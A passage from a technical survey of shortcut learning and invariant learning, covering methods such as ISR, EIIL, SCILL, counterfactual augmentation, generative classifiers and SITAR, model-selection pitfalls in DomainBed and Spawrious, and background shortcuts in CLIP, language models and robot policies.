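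If the average backgrounds in two countries are (1, 0) and (0, 1), they differ by (1, −1), so ISR-Mean removes greenness minus greyness but keeps the projection t, the same mistake IRM makes. Adding a third country with average (1, 1) lets ISR-Mean remove t too. In general, ISR-Mean needs d_e + 1 environments with means in general position, but unlike IRM it needs no condition on the variances. This matters in the earlier example, where greenness was the only background property and had different means and variances in two countries. Greenness alone failed the invariance test, but IRM kept it because one weighted sum of shape and greenness passed. ISR-Mean removes greenness because the average cows differ only in that property.

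A variant called ISR-Cov subtracts covariances within a class instead of averages. Two countries leave

Σ₁ − Σ₂ = (σ₁² − σ₂²)·BBᵀ,

which exposes every background direction at once if the variances differ. Two environments are therefore enough. If greenness and greyness have variance 1 in both countries, the difference is zero and the method learns nothing. If both have variance 2 in the second country, it removes both. But the model assumes that all background variances change together. If only the ground became more variable, ISR-Cov would leave the sky in the representation. Sampling noise can also hide the difference when the variances are close, so Wang and colleagues combine the results from many pairs of environments.

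Adding classes can reduce the number of environments needed, because each class has its own averages to compare. With k classes and d_e background dimensions, ⌈d_e/k⌉ + 1 environments are enough if the averages are sufficiently varied. For 100 background dimensions and ten kinds of animal, that is 11 environments instead of 101. The two-class model of cows and camels doesn't get this reduction, because its average camel background is the mirror image of its average cow background.

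Both versions matched the oracle with only a few environments on the cows-and-camels test of Aubin and colleagues. On the Gaussian test, which has five background features, they matched it once there were more than five environments.

Photographs do not follow a linear model, so Wang and colleagues applied their methods to the last hidden layer of trained networks. On the pictures of waterbirds and landbirds, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from 62.9% with ERM to 76.1% with ISR-Mean and 82.5% with ISR-Cov. ISR-Cov added little to networks trained with GroupDRO, which minimizes the loss on the worst group, as they already reached 90.8%. On CelebA, a set of portraits in which gender is a shortcut for hair colour, ISR-Cov raised worst-group accuracy from 46.4% to 79.7% but lowered average accuracy from 95.1% to 90.1%.

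These gains required more information than a country label. The two "environments" for the birds were water and land backgrounds, so the researchers needed to know the spurious feature, the background, for each training picture. ISR-Mean still reached 73.4% when only a random tenth of the pictures had these labels.

### Inventing environments when the labels are missing

Many datasets do not record where each picture came from. For these, group inference creates substitute environments using a reference model that relies on the shortcut, often an ordinary ERM model. EIIL divides the data into two groups so that the label's relation to the reference model's output differs as much as possible between them. If 90% of backgrounds match the animal, the first group contains the cows on grass and camels on sand, and the second contains the 10% that don't match. P(cow | green) is 1 in the first group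 and 0 in the second, so the background alone fails the invariance test.

*When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) gives two criteria that such groups must meet. "Falsity exposure" requires that if a function of the background is informative about the label, its relation to the label differs between groups. "Label balance" requires the same class proportions in every group. Both criteria apply when shape and background are independent given the label. Chen and colleagues set aside the case where the background depends on the label only through the shape, because invariance alone cannot exclude the background in that case.

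A second shortcut is enough to violate falsity exposure. Suppose the ground matches the animal 90% of the time and the sky 80%, independently of each other given the animal. When the two disagree, the ground is more reliable, so the reference model's decisions follow the ground. EIIL then separates the pictures where the ground matches the animal from the rest. The sky matches the animal 80% of the time in both groups, so it passes the invariance test, and an ideal invariant learner will use it together with the shape.

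Label balance fails in practice too. On MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, the ratio of one label to another was 2.87 in one of EIIL's groups and 0.17 in the other. If these were the ratios of cows to camels, and shape matched the animal 75% of the time, an animal with a cow-like shape would be a cow with probability 0.90 in one group and 0.34 in the other, so the test would reject shape.

Chen and colleagues' alternative, SCILL, groups pictures by the reference model's output instead of by whether that output is correct. It keeps splitting a group until a statistical test no longer finds a relation between output and label within it. Green ground with a grey sky might form one group and sand with a clear sky another, so that the background no longer helps predict the label within a group. SCILL then reweights the pictures so that every group has the same class proportions. If the reference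 model depends only on the background and predicts as well as the background allows, the best solution provably doesn't use the shortcut. But if the reference model uses shape too, the grouping can also hide useful information about shape.

They tested the two-shortcut case on coloured digits with an added patch. With IRM's penalty and settings chosen on data like the test data, accuracy was 54.5% for ERM, 63.6% for EIIL and 67.5% for SCILL, while the best shape-based classifier would reach 75%. Replacing the learned reference model with the true background rule raised SCILL's accuracy to 70.2%. Deliberately unbalancing the labels then lowered it to 59.4%, which supports the second criterion.

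### The same cow on another background

If every training cow stands on grass and every camel on sand, more data like this can't show whether the label follows the animal or the ground. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) makes the same point with a Gaussian model in which spurious and robust features play similar roles in the original data. A picture of one of those cows moved to sand, still labeled "cow", shows that the label follows the animal. This picture is a counterfactual example because it shows how the input would have looked with one factor changed.

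How much an edited picture helps depends on how the learner uses it. The earlier classifier, with weights of 1 on shape and 0.8 on background, scores cows lower on sand than on grass but labels both correctly, so adding the edited picture to its training set changes nothing. Requiring both pictures to get the same score, however, forces the background weight to zero, because the pictures differ only in the background.

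In a linear model, each such pair removes one direction. In the earlier example of two countries with means (1, 0) and (0, 1), uncorrelated properties and unit variances, one pair that changes only the greenness of the ground forces the weight on greenness to zero. The learner can no longer use the projection t, and greyness alone fails the invariance test, so the edited pair has the same effect as adding a third country. With 100 independent background properties and no useful variation between countries, removing them all would take 100 pairs that change different combinations of them. A non-linear network may need many more, because equal scores for one cow do not guarantee equal scores for another.

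A pair can also keep the background and change the animal. *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision* (Teney, Abbasnedjad and van den Hengel, 2020) uses pairs of nearly identical examples with different labels, found in existing image and text datasets. For a cow and a camel on the same grass, its objective would align the gradient of the classifier's output with the difference between the two pictures. The method improved accuracy on shifted test data.

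Someone has to specify what counts as background. In *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021) use human annotations, such as boxes around the object. They alter the area outside the box and keep the label, or alter the object so that the old label no longer applies. *Counterfactual Generative Networks* (2021) instead trains a generator to combine factors such as object and background in combinations missing from the data. It gives a purple cow on the moon as an example of what a classifier should still recognize.

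Deng and Jia use a pair to check what a model has already learned. They vary the learned feature in a picture, and if the label stays the same, the feature is spurious. This would detect the low-entropy backgrounds on which IB-IRM fails.

Perfect pairs would produce a predictor whose output never changes with the background. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) proves a generalization guarantee for such a predictor across "causally compatible" environments. In these environments, how often each combination of animal and background occurs may change, but the class proportions and the appearance of each combination stay the same.

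Imperfect edits weaken this approach. A box around a cow usually contains some grass, and a generator may change the animal's outline along with the ground. If an edit replaces the ground but leaves the sky, the classifier can still use the sky. *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2022) describes a text-review task where training on counterfactual examples does not produce a robust classifier.

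### Modelling the whole picture

A generative classifier needs neither environment labels nor edited pictures. It learns p(x | y), the distribution of pictures for each class, and uses Bayes' rule to choose the class under which a new picture is most probable. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) build such image classifiers using diffusion models, which are networks trained to remove noise from pictures. They add noise to the new picture, have the network estimate that noise once given the label "cow" and once given "camel", and choose the class with the smaller error. Averaging the errors over many noise samples makes the comparison more reliable.

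A generative classifier should rely less on shortcuts because it has to model the whole picture, including the animal. Once the background gives the right answer for most cows, an ordinary classifier has little loss left on those pictures and learns little more from them. On a set of online comments, the gradient from majority examples quickly vanished for the ordinary classifier but not for the generative one. Adding a model of just the text, p(x), to the ordinary objective did not help, so the gain did not come from learning to model the input alone.

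The table gives accuracy in percent. "Shifted" means accuracy on the worst group or in an unseen environment, depending on the dataset. "Best other" is the best of three methods designed to reduce shortcut learning or rebalance the data.

| Dataset | ERM, shifted | Best other, shifted | Generative, shifted | ERM, ordinary test | Generative, ordinary test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 32.2 | 32.9 | 79.4 | 88.8 | 96.8 |
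| CelebA | 50.5 | 68.9 | 69.4 | 92.4 | 91.2 |
| Tumour slides (Camelyon) | 78.3 | 78.3 | 90.8 | 95.2 | 98.3 |
| Satellite images (FMoW) | 27.5 | 31.8 | 35.8 | 51.1 | 62.8 |
| Online comments | 53.3 | 58.1 | 61.4 | 90.6 | 79.8 |

The researchers trained all models from scratch and chose settings without using the worst groups. Gains in worst-group accuracy ranged from half a point over the best alternative on CelebA to 46 points on the birds. On the comments, worst-group accuracy improved, but the score on the ordinary test fell by 11 points.

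A linear example shows when the approach helps. Linear discriminant analysis models each class as a Gaussian with a shared covariance. If the features are independent within each class, the weight on a feature is proportional to the difference between the class averages divided by the variance within a class. Suppose the shape measurement averages +1 for cows and −1 for camels, with standard deviation 0.15, and the background is ±1 and matches the animal 90% of the time. With unlimited data, the background weight is only 5% of the shape weight. If the shape's standard deviation is 0.6 instead, the background weight is 80% of the shape weight. The classifier then misclassifies 37% of cows on sand, compared with 5% for a classifier that uses shape alone.

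This agrees with the simulations of Li and colleagues, which also included about a thousand irrelevant features. With the consistent shape, discriminant analysis put almost no weight on the background after 16 examples, while logistic regression needed thousands. With the more variable shape, discriminant analysis did worse than logistic regression on ordinary and shifted data. Discriminant analysis, like entropy penalties, favours features that vary little within a class, and a background that always matches the animal does not vary at all. Classifying a picture with a diffusion model also takes many passes through the network for every class, which Li and colleagues say requires an impractical amount of computation.

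### Reducing sensitivity to suspected shortcuts

Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025), in *Shortcut Invariance*, keep an ordinary classifier but make it less sensitive to features that look like shortcuts. Their method, SITAR, first learns a compressed description of the picture whose coordinates z₁, z₂, … should each represent a separate factor, such as colour or outline. It then measures the correlation vⱼ between each coordinate and the label, ignoring the sign. During training it adds noise to each coordinate in proportion to vⱼ, and penalizes any change this makes in the classifier's output f. For small noise of strength α, the main effect is an extra loss of roughly

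α² Σⱼ vⱼ²·(∂f/∂zⱼ)²,

apart from factors that depend on the classification loss and a term for curvature. The penalty is largest for coordinates that correlate strongly with the label.

Pal and colleagues trained SITAR on coloured digits with 25% label noise and tested it with the colours mostly reversed. When colour matched the label in 90% of the training pictures, SITAR's test accuracy was 71.5%, compared with 27.3% for ERM. When colour always matched in training, SITAR scored 70.3% and ERM fell to 0%. When colour carried no information, SITAR did slightly worse than ERM, with 69.9% compared with 73.8%.

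The result with perfectly matching colours assumes that the coordinate most correlated with the label is the wrong one to use, which the data cannot confirm. This assumption can easily be false for clear photographs. If one coordinate represents the animal's shape perfectly and another represents a background that matches 90% of the time, their correlations with the label are 1 and 0.8. SITAR then penalizes sensitivity to shape about 1.6 times as heavily as sensitivity to the background. The assumption is more plausible if the shape is spread over many coordinates, each weakly correlated with the label. SITAR also needs the factors to be in separate coordinates. When Pal and colleagues weakened the pressure to separate them, accuracy on the reversed colours fell to about 10%.

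When the training photographs included no mismatched pictures, SITAR raised worst-group accuracy from 27.5% to 58.9% on hair colour, but only from 23.9% to 31.0% on the birds, where guessing would give 50%. With a pretrained network and some mismatched pictures, it reached 87.3% on the birds, compared with 72.6% for ERM and 86.7% for a method that retrains on ERM's mistakes. Pal and colleagues also list a generative classifier at 79.4%, but Li and colleagues obtained that figure without pretraining, so the comparison is not fair. On tumour slides from unseen hospitals, SITAR reached 83.3 ± 2.1%, close to ERM's 81.6 ± 0.6%.

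### Using the background in the new country

Discarding the background can waste useful information. If cows in a new country nearly always stand on sand, sand is good evidence for a cow there. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) shows how a learner can learn this from unlabelled pictures if it already has a reliable predictor based on shape.

The shape predictor supplies provisional labels, called pseudo-labels, and the learner measures how they relate to the background. Some pseudo-labels are wrong, so the method corrects for their error rates:

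P(cow | background) = (q + ε₀ − 1)/(ε₀ + ε₁ − 1).

Here q is the share of pictures with that background that have the pseudo-label "cow", ε₁ is the share of cows with the pseudo-label "cow", and ε₀ is the share of camels with the pseudo-label "camel". The learner can estimate all three without true labels. It then adds the log-odds of a cow given the shape to the log-odds given the background, and subtracts the overall log-odds of a cow.

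Suppose the shape is right 75% of the time and the background matches the animal only 10% of the time in the new country, with equal numbers of cows and camels. The method draws each pseudo-label at random, choosing "cow" with probability 0.75 for a cow-like shape and 0.25 for a camel-like one. Both ε₀ and ε₁ are then 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625. Among pictures with grass, 40% have the pseudo-label "cow", and the correction gives (0.4 + 0.625 − 1)/0.25 = 0.1, the true probability that a picture with grass shows a cow. For a cow-like shape on grass, the combined probability of a cow is 0.25, so the classifier treats grass as strong evidence for a camel. It is right 90% of the time, compared with 75% for shape alone and 10% for a classifier that kept the training rule. In a simulation with these frequencies, the method reached 89.2%, IRM 74.9% and ERM 9.9%.

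The proof requires the shape's relation to the label to be the same in the new country, and the probabilities predicted from the shape to be accurate. The shape must also be at least weakly informative about the label, and shape and background must be independent given the label. The method still reached 88.6% accuracy in another simulation that violated this last condition, so the condition is not always necessary. Gains on real images were smaller. When a model trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons was tested on sketches, adaptation raised its accuracy from 69.7% to 71.8%.

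The method can also reduce accuracy when the independence condition fails, as it does with the annotator who recognizes every animal but writes the wrong name 25% of the time. The background now depends on the animal, not on the recorded label, so it adds no information beyond the shape. If 90% of backgrounds match the animal in the new country, 70% of pictures with grass receive the pseudo-label "cow". The formula gives (0.7 + 0.625 − 1)/0.25 = 1.3, which the method caps at 1. The method then labels every animal on grass a cow, whatever its shape, and misidentifies 10% of the animals, although shape alone would identify all of them. When the shape fully identifies the animal but the labels are noisy, discarding the background is safer.

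In *Beyond Invariance*, Sun, Murphy and colleagues (2023) train a classifier to predict animal and background together, which requires background labels for at least some training pictures. To adapt to the new country, the method estimates how common each combination is there by alternating two steps. It computes the probability of each combination for every unlabelled picture under the current estimate, then averages these probabilities to get the next estimate. The objective has no misleading local optima. In the example above, the method would find that cows on grass make up 5% of the pictures and camels on grass 45%, and would give a cow-like shape on grass the same probability of 0.25. It assumes that each combination looks the same in both places, so it does not cover cows on a new kind of ground.

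Adapting a model to how often each combination occurs in one place favours the combinations that are common there. On the bird pictures, the method of Sun and colleagues raised accuracy on the worst combination from 86.0% for ERM to 93.7% when they selected models by worst-group accuracy. On CelebA, it raised accuracy to about 98% on two combinations of hair colour and gender but lowered accuracy on the worst combination from 80.8% to 51.3%. That combination is probably blond men, who make up less than 1% of the training pictures. Using gender improves predictions for most people but makes them worse for this group. Sun and colleagues warn that any such use of a sensitive attribute needs evidence that it is beneficial, and that there can be good reasons to avoid it.

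Adaptation is therefore most useful when many unlabelled pictures are available, the frequencies stay fixed long enough to use them, and average accuracy matters more than accuracy on rare combinations. A classifier given a single picture from an unknown country cannot estimate these frequencies. Even a successful adaptation can become a new shortcut. If the cows move from sand to pasture and the camels move the other way, so that 90% of backgrounds match again, the adapted classifier is right only 10% of the time until it adapts again, while the shape predictor is still right 75% of the time.

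## What experiments show, and how the choice of model changes the result

The accuracies reported for all these methods depend partly on how researchers chose which trained model to report. The clearest example is anti-causal coloured MNIST, the version whose colour depends on a noisy label. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* reports test accuracies of 67.0% for IRM and 16.8% for ERM on this dataset in its main results. Nguyen and colleagues list IRM at 16.5%, ERM at 17.2% and their own method, CE-IRM, at 17.5%. They copied the IRM figure from the earlier paper's appendix, which repeats the experiment with a different rule for choosing the settings.

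### Choosing settings with and without the test environment

In the earlier paper, the researchers trained IRM with 25 values of the penalty strength λ between 0.1 and 18,000 and kept the model with the highest accuracy on validation pictures held back from training. The table gives the test accuracy in percent when the validation pictures came from the training environments and when they came from the test environment. The CE-IRM figure is from Nguyen and colleagues, who used only validation pictures from the training environments.

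| Method | Validation on training environments | Validation on test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 17.2 ± 0.6 | 16.8 ± 0.8 |
| IRM | 16.5 ± 2.5 | 67.0 ± 1.7 |
| IB-ERM | 17.7 ± 0.5 | 50.2 ± 0.5 |
| IB-IRM | 18.4 ± 1.4 | 67.7 ± 1.8 |
| CE-IRM | 17.5 ± 1.3 | – |

On validation pictures from the two training environments, a model that follows the colour averages 85% accuracy and one that follows the digit averages 75%. The first selection rule therefore rejects exactly the values of λ for which IRM worked. When the researchers raised the validation share from 5% to 20% of the data, every method still scored below 20% test accuracy.

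The second rule works because the colour agrees with only 10% of the labels in the test environment, so any model that follows the colour scores badly on the validation pictures. But the rule used 2,500 labelled pictures from an environment that is supposed to be unseen. Someone with that many labelled pictures could train a model to predict the opposite of the label the colour suggests, which would be right 90% of the time there. The rule also explains IB-ERM's 50.2%. A model that gives every picture the same answer has about that accuracy, and the rule selects such a model if all the others follow the colour.

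The original IRM experiment had the same problem. According to Kamath and colleagues, it chose IRMv1's settings to maximise the lowest accuracy across the training and test environments, but chose ERM's arbitrarily. IRMv1 still did better when Kamath and colleagues gave both methods random settings, so the penalty does have an effect on this dataset. However, choosing a model by its performance on the training environments would have led to a higher test loss than always predicting zero. Kamath and colleagues know of no principled way to choose the penalty's weight, λ.

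Later comparisons can use the same settings. *DivIL* (2025) compares IRM, V-REx and a third penalty, Fishr, on coloured MNIST using earlier code with few changes. It sets λ to 91,257.18613115903, a value it attributes to a random search over 50 trials for IRM. If that was the search Kamath and colleagues describe, information from the test environment still influences a comparison published six years after the original.

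### Why validation misses a shortcut that never varies

The colour's reliability differs between the two training environments, which is evidence against relying on it, but selecting models by accuracy does not use that evidence. Selecting by accuracy on a held-out training environment would still favour the colour, because a model that follows it is right 80% or 90% of the time, depending on which environment is held out, and a model that follows the digit is right less often.

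A selection rule could instead measure how much the relation between a model's predictions and the label varies between environments. Choosing the right model would then mean losing ten points of validation accuracy. The training data do not determine how much accuracy to give up, and minimizing variation alone would favor a model that always gives the same answer.

Validation cannot detect a shortcut that is equally reliable in every available environment. Suppose the background matches the animal in 90% of photographs from each country in the data, and the shape matches it in 75%. A classifier that uses the background will then score higher than one that uses the shape, whether the validation set is a sample of photographs from the training countries or a whole country left out of training. If the shape instead identifies the animal perfectly, validation cannot distinguish a classifier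 that uses only shape from ones that also use the background and would fail on red rock.

Validation on the training environments can still be useful when the shape is more reliable than the shortcut and the shortcut has exceptions. On ten-class coloured MNIST, where the digit determines the label, the two selection rules gave results within about one point of each other for all four methods. A model that relies more on the digit and less on the colour also makes fewer mistakes on the training environments, so it scores better under both rules.

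### DomainBed and what its averages hide

Early studies selected models in different ways, which made comparisons between methods hard to interpret. To address this, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, built DomainBed, a common test suite of seven datasets, nine algorithms and three model selection rules. They found that carefully implemented ERM matched or exceeded the best methods of the time, and argued that an algorithm without a selection rule is incomplete.

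DomainBed tests a model on one environment after training it on the others, and repeats this for each environment. *SAND-mask* (2021) describes three rules for selecting a model. The first takes validation pictures from the training environments, the second leaves out each training environment in turn for validation, and the third uses the test environment. The table gives ERM's accuracy in percent under each rule. The figures for the second rule come from Li and colleagues, who developed the noisy-encoder method, and the others come from *SAND-mask*.

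| Source of validation pictures | Coloured MNIST | Camera traps | Average of seven datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-out training environments | 36.7 | 41.4 | 63.2 |
| All training environments | 51.5 | 46.1 | 66.6 |
| Test environment | 57.8 | 53.0 | 68.7 |

The selection rule changes ERM's average by up to 5.5 points. With the rule held fixed, the noisy-encoder method beat ERM by 1.7 points. Comparing numbers from papers that used different rules can therefore easily show an improvement that is due only to the rules.

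The coloured MNIST averages also hide ERM's failure on the environment with reversed colours. For that test, ERM trains on the 80% and 90% environments, follows the colour and should be right about 10% of the time. When ERM is tested on either of the other environments, its training data include the reversed one, so the colour agrees with the label in only 45% or 50% of the pooled training pictures. ERM should then follow the digit and be right 75% of the time. The average over the three tests is about 53%, close to the 51.5% in the table.

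*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) shows how much worst-case accuracy depends on the choice of training environments. Adding an environment where the colour usually agreed with the label left a large gap between the worst and median accuracy, while adding one where it usually disagreed made the gap much smaller. The same arithmetic explains the difference. With agreement rates of 90%, 80% and 70% in training, the colour matches the label 80% of the time and predicts it better than the digit does. With rates of 90%, 80% and 20%, the colour matches only 63% of the time, so the digit is the better predictor. This gain requires no invariance penalty, because changing the pooled data changes which feature ERM relies on.

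Most of DomainBed's other datasets are not designed to reverse a shortcut. *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) makes this criticism of DomainBed apart from coloured MNIST, and of several collections of natural photographs. In one set of satellite images, for instance, the test pictures are several years newer than the training pictures, but nobody arranged for a misleading correlation to reverse. If cows in the test country still stand on grass 90% of the time, a classifier that uses the grass may well score higher than one that ignores it. ERM's good results on such data are therefore weak evidence that it avoids harmful shortcuts.

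Pretraining complicates the comparison further. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that the usual definition of the task does not address pretrained weights, and argues that researchers should reduce the risk of leaking information about the test environment. For example, if a network's pretraining pictures included many cows on beaches, a beach is not really an unseen environment when the network is tested on cows there.

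Recent work on invariance penalties still relies partly on synthetic tests in which the spurious correlation reverses in a known way. *Environment-Conditioned Tail Reweighting for Invariant Learning Under Mixed Shifts* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight to difficult examples, such as cows on sand, within each environment, and uses the same weights in the loss and in an IRMv1-like penalty. In its hardest synthetic setting, the stable feature agrees with the label 80% of the time in every environment. The spurious feature agrees 99.9% and 90% of the time in the training environments but 20% and 0.1% in the test environments, which also have noisier features.

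Accuracy on the worst group was 68.4% when the weights were used in both places and 60.5% when they affected only the loss. In the easiest setting, the difference was 3.2 points. This supports using them in both, since an average over a whole environment can hide errors on its few exceptions. But the spurious feature's reliability varied between the training environments, so the result does not show that the method can remove a shortcut that stays constant.

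### Spawrious: a realistic background that passes the test

Lynch and colleagues built *Spawrious* to test reversed backgrounds in realistic pictures. They used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make about 152,000 pictures of four dog breeds in six kinds of place. They varied the fur, pose and time of day in the prompts, and discarded pictures whose automatic captions lacked keywords such as "dog". Each breed has the same number of pictures, so rebalancing the classes cannot solve the problem.

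In the "one-to-one" datasets, each breed has its own main background, and all four breeds share a second one. In the easiest dataset, 97% of bulldogs in the first training environment are in a desert and 3% are on a beach. In the second training environment, the shares are 87% and 13%. The other breeds have the same proportions, with dirt, jungle or snow in place of the desert. At test time, every bulldog is on dirt, the main background for labradors in training.

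Lynch and colleagues intend the change from 97% to 87% to let methods such as IRM recognize the background as spurious. But IRM's constraint depends on how often pictures with a given background show each breed, which is the same in both environments. Every desert picture shows a bulldog, and a quarter of beach pictures do, because all breeds are equally common there. The background therefore passes an exact invariance test, both by itself and together with the dog's appearance, which makes it a spurious invariant feature in the strict sense.

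Methods that compare the distribution of features can still detect the beach background, because the share of beach pictures rises from 3% in one environment to 13% in the other. CORAL, for example, penalizes differences between environments in the mean and covariance of the features. The dogs look the same in both environments, so this penalty need not remove their features.

The other three datasets are "many-to-many". In the easiest, bulldogs are on dirt and dachshunds in the jungle in the first training environment, and they swap backgrounds in the second. Labradors and corgis swap snow and beach in the same way. The relation between the exact background and the breed therefore changes between environments, but a coarser feature is invariant. Dirt or jungle always means a bulldog or a dachshund, with equal probability, and snow or beach always means a Labrador or a corgi. At test time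 the two pairs of breeds exchange backgrounds. A classifier that used the background to choose the pair and the dog's appearance only to choose within it would be perfect in training and wrong on every test picture.

The researchers fine-tuned two pretrained networks, ResNet-18 and the larger ResNet-50. The table shows their average test accuracies, in percent, over the three difficulty levels of each kind. GroupDRO minimizes the loss of the worst group, and MMD-AAE is another method that matches feature distributions.

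| Method | One-to-one, ResNet-18 | One-to-one, ResNet-50 | Many-to-many, ResNet-18 | Many-to-many, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.2 | 75.1 | 57.0 | 65.2 |
| IRM | 67.7 | 75.6 | 53.4 | 68.3 |
| GroupDRO | 67.2 | 77.8 | 59.9 | 67.3 |
| CORAL | 76.7 | 83.5 | 64.8 | 71.5 |
| MMD-AAE | 76.5 | 75.6 | 67.3 | 64.8 |

All methods scored 98% to 99% on new pictures from the training distribution. Across all six datasets, ERM averaged 63% with the smaller network and 70% with the larger one, roughly 30 points lower. The researchers selected models by accuracy on the training environments, where near-perfect scores made the models hard to tell apart.

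On the one-to-one datasets, IRM did about as well as ERM, and CORAL did seven to eight points better. This would be expected if IRM's constraint permits a model to use the background and CORAL's penalty does not. MMD-AAE's results fit this explanation less well, because its lead matched CORAL's with the smaller network but almost disappeared with the larger one. Over all six datasets, MMD-AAE fell from first place to nearly last when the network changed, so a ranking based on one network can be misleading.

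The errors followed the backgrounds. In the hardest one-to-one dataset, ERM mistook bulldogs on mountains for dachshunds, whose main training background was mountains. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to ERM, though, since Lynch and colleagues set the difficulty levels by ERM's performance. They also report spreads such as "±0.03" beside percentages, which could mean 0.03 or 3 percentage points. If they mean 3 points, many of the smaller differences are within the noise.

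### Animals in unusual places, seen by CLIP

Large pretrained models are trained on far more combinations of animal and background than any of these training sets contain. OpenAI's CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned pictures, can classify a picture by comparing it with the names of the classes. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) tested it on Waterbirds, which pastes cut-out birds onto photographs of water or land. CLIP correctly classified 88.3% of waterbirds on water but 70.1% on land, and 99.1% of landbirds on land but 90.5% on water. The birds on both backgrounds come from the same collection of cut-outs, so these drops are good evidence that the background affects the answer.

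Pasted birds can look unnatural, so later tests use unedited photographs. *SwordBench* (2026) describes one such dataset, CounterAnimal, which contains iNaturalist photographs of 45 kinds of animal, divided into those with common backgrounds and those with uncommon ones, such as a polar bear on grass. CLIP models classified the common pictures fairly well but were significantly less accurate on the uncommon ones. The dataset's creators attribute this drop partly to reliance on the background.

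*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) shows that this explanation is incomplete. When the CLIP models were tested again on pictures cropped around the animal, with the background replaced by grey, a gap between the two groups remained. The animals in the uncommon pictures must be harder to recognize for another reason too, perhaps because they are in unusual poses or partly hidden. Natural photographs avoid the artificial look of the pasted birds in Waterbirds, but the results are harder to interpret because such differences are not controlled.

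*Concept Regions Matter* (2025) grouped pictures by background and recorded which classes CLIP predicted most often for each group. For pictures with railway tracks, CLIP often predicted "locomotive" or "bullet train", even when the labelled object had nothing to do with trains. Unlike an accuracy gap, this result shows which wrong classes CLIP tends to predict, but it does not measure how many errors the tracks cause.

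None of these tests shows that the shortcut was invariant in CLIP's training data. Trains probably appear with tracks in most of the sources, but the studies do not compare how strong that association is across sources. Until someone does, it is safer to call the association common than invariant.

*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) examines a shortcut that is constant by design. It rearranges CounterAnimal into pairs of similar animals, such as ptarmigans and prairie chickens, and shows each animal against only one background during adaptation to the task. The test consists mostly of the opposite pairings, with some held-out images of the familiar ones. As with cows that all stand on grass, the adaptation data cannot expose the shortcut, so a model can succeed only through what it learned before, here through pretraining meant to make its features independent of the background. This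 is a sensible test of the pretraining, but success would not mean that the adaptation method had identified the shortcut.

### Names and facts in language models

Text contains associations that play the same role as the grass. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) invented 20,000 people with six attributes each, such as a birth city and an employer. With probability ρ, a person's surname determined an attribute; otherwise, the attribute was random. They trained small language models on descriptions of half of these people and taught the models to answer "I don't know" about unfamiliar people.

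As ρ increased, the models recalled fewer facts about people in their training data and were less likely to answer "I don't know" about others. Models with a billion parameters did no better in this respect than models with 100 million. The surname is useful evidence when ρ is high, so guessing from it is reasonable on average, but it becomes harmful when the model states the guess as a fact about a particular person.

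The same study tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and two smaller open models on factual questions. It could not control the associations in the models' training text, so it measured how often the entities in the question and the answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles. The greater this overlap, the more confident the models were and the more consistently they repeated an answer over ten attempts. For the two smaller models, methods that try to detect false answers did barely better than chance on the questions with the greatest overlap.

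This evidence is less direct than the experiment with invented people. Two names can share many articles because they are connected in reality, and a model should be more confident about facts it has read often. The study shows that strong associations can accompany confident errors in large models from 2025. It has no shift between training and test, so it gives no accuracy drop to compare with those for images. It also doesn't separate the training text into sources, so it doesn't show whether the associations would have passed an invariance test.

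### Robots that follow the camera angle

In robotics, the division of training data into sources can itself create the shortcut. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) studied policies, which are models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. The policies were trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million recorded episodes from many separately gathered datasets. In a simulator, the researchers told three of these policies to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one dataset. All three consistently tried to pick up a coke can, a task found only in another dataset.

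The explanation is that the surroundings reveal which dataset a scene resembles, and the dataset suggests the task. Let u stand for the task and v for an irrelevant factor such as the camera angle. Xing and colleagues assume that u and v are independent within each dataset. For two equally large datasets that share no tasks and no camera angles, they measure the correlation after pooling by

2·I(u; v)/(H(u) + H(v)) = 4/(C + 4),

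where C is the sum of the entropies of u and v within both datasets, in bits. If each dataset has one task and one angle, C is 0 and the measure is 1, so the angle determines the task completely. If each has four equally common tasks and four equally common angles, C is 8 and the measure falls to 0.33. Variety within each dataset weakens the shortcut even though the datasets still have nothing in common.

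The camera angle would pass an invariance test that treats the datasets as environments, because no angle occurs in both datasets. Backgrounds found in only one country passed for the same reason.

Xing and colleagues reproduced the problem with a real robot arm. They fine-tuned π₀, a policy already trained on large robot datasets, on demonstrations of one instruction filmed from one angle and a second instruction filmed from another. When they swapped the angles, the robot succeeded in 20% of trials and often carried out the task paired with that angle in training. After they added recordings of a third object from both angles, success rose to 75% and the robot no longer followed the camera angle. Generating artificial views of each scene from the other angle instead raised success from 20% to 55%.

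The third object gives the two sources something in common, like a cow photographed on both grass and sand. Adding variety without such overlap can make matters worse. In a simulated test, the researchers increased the number of camera angles from two to ten but gave each task its own angle. A smaller policy, MiniVLA, then failed on every new combination of task and angle.
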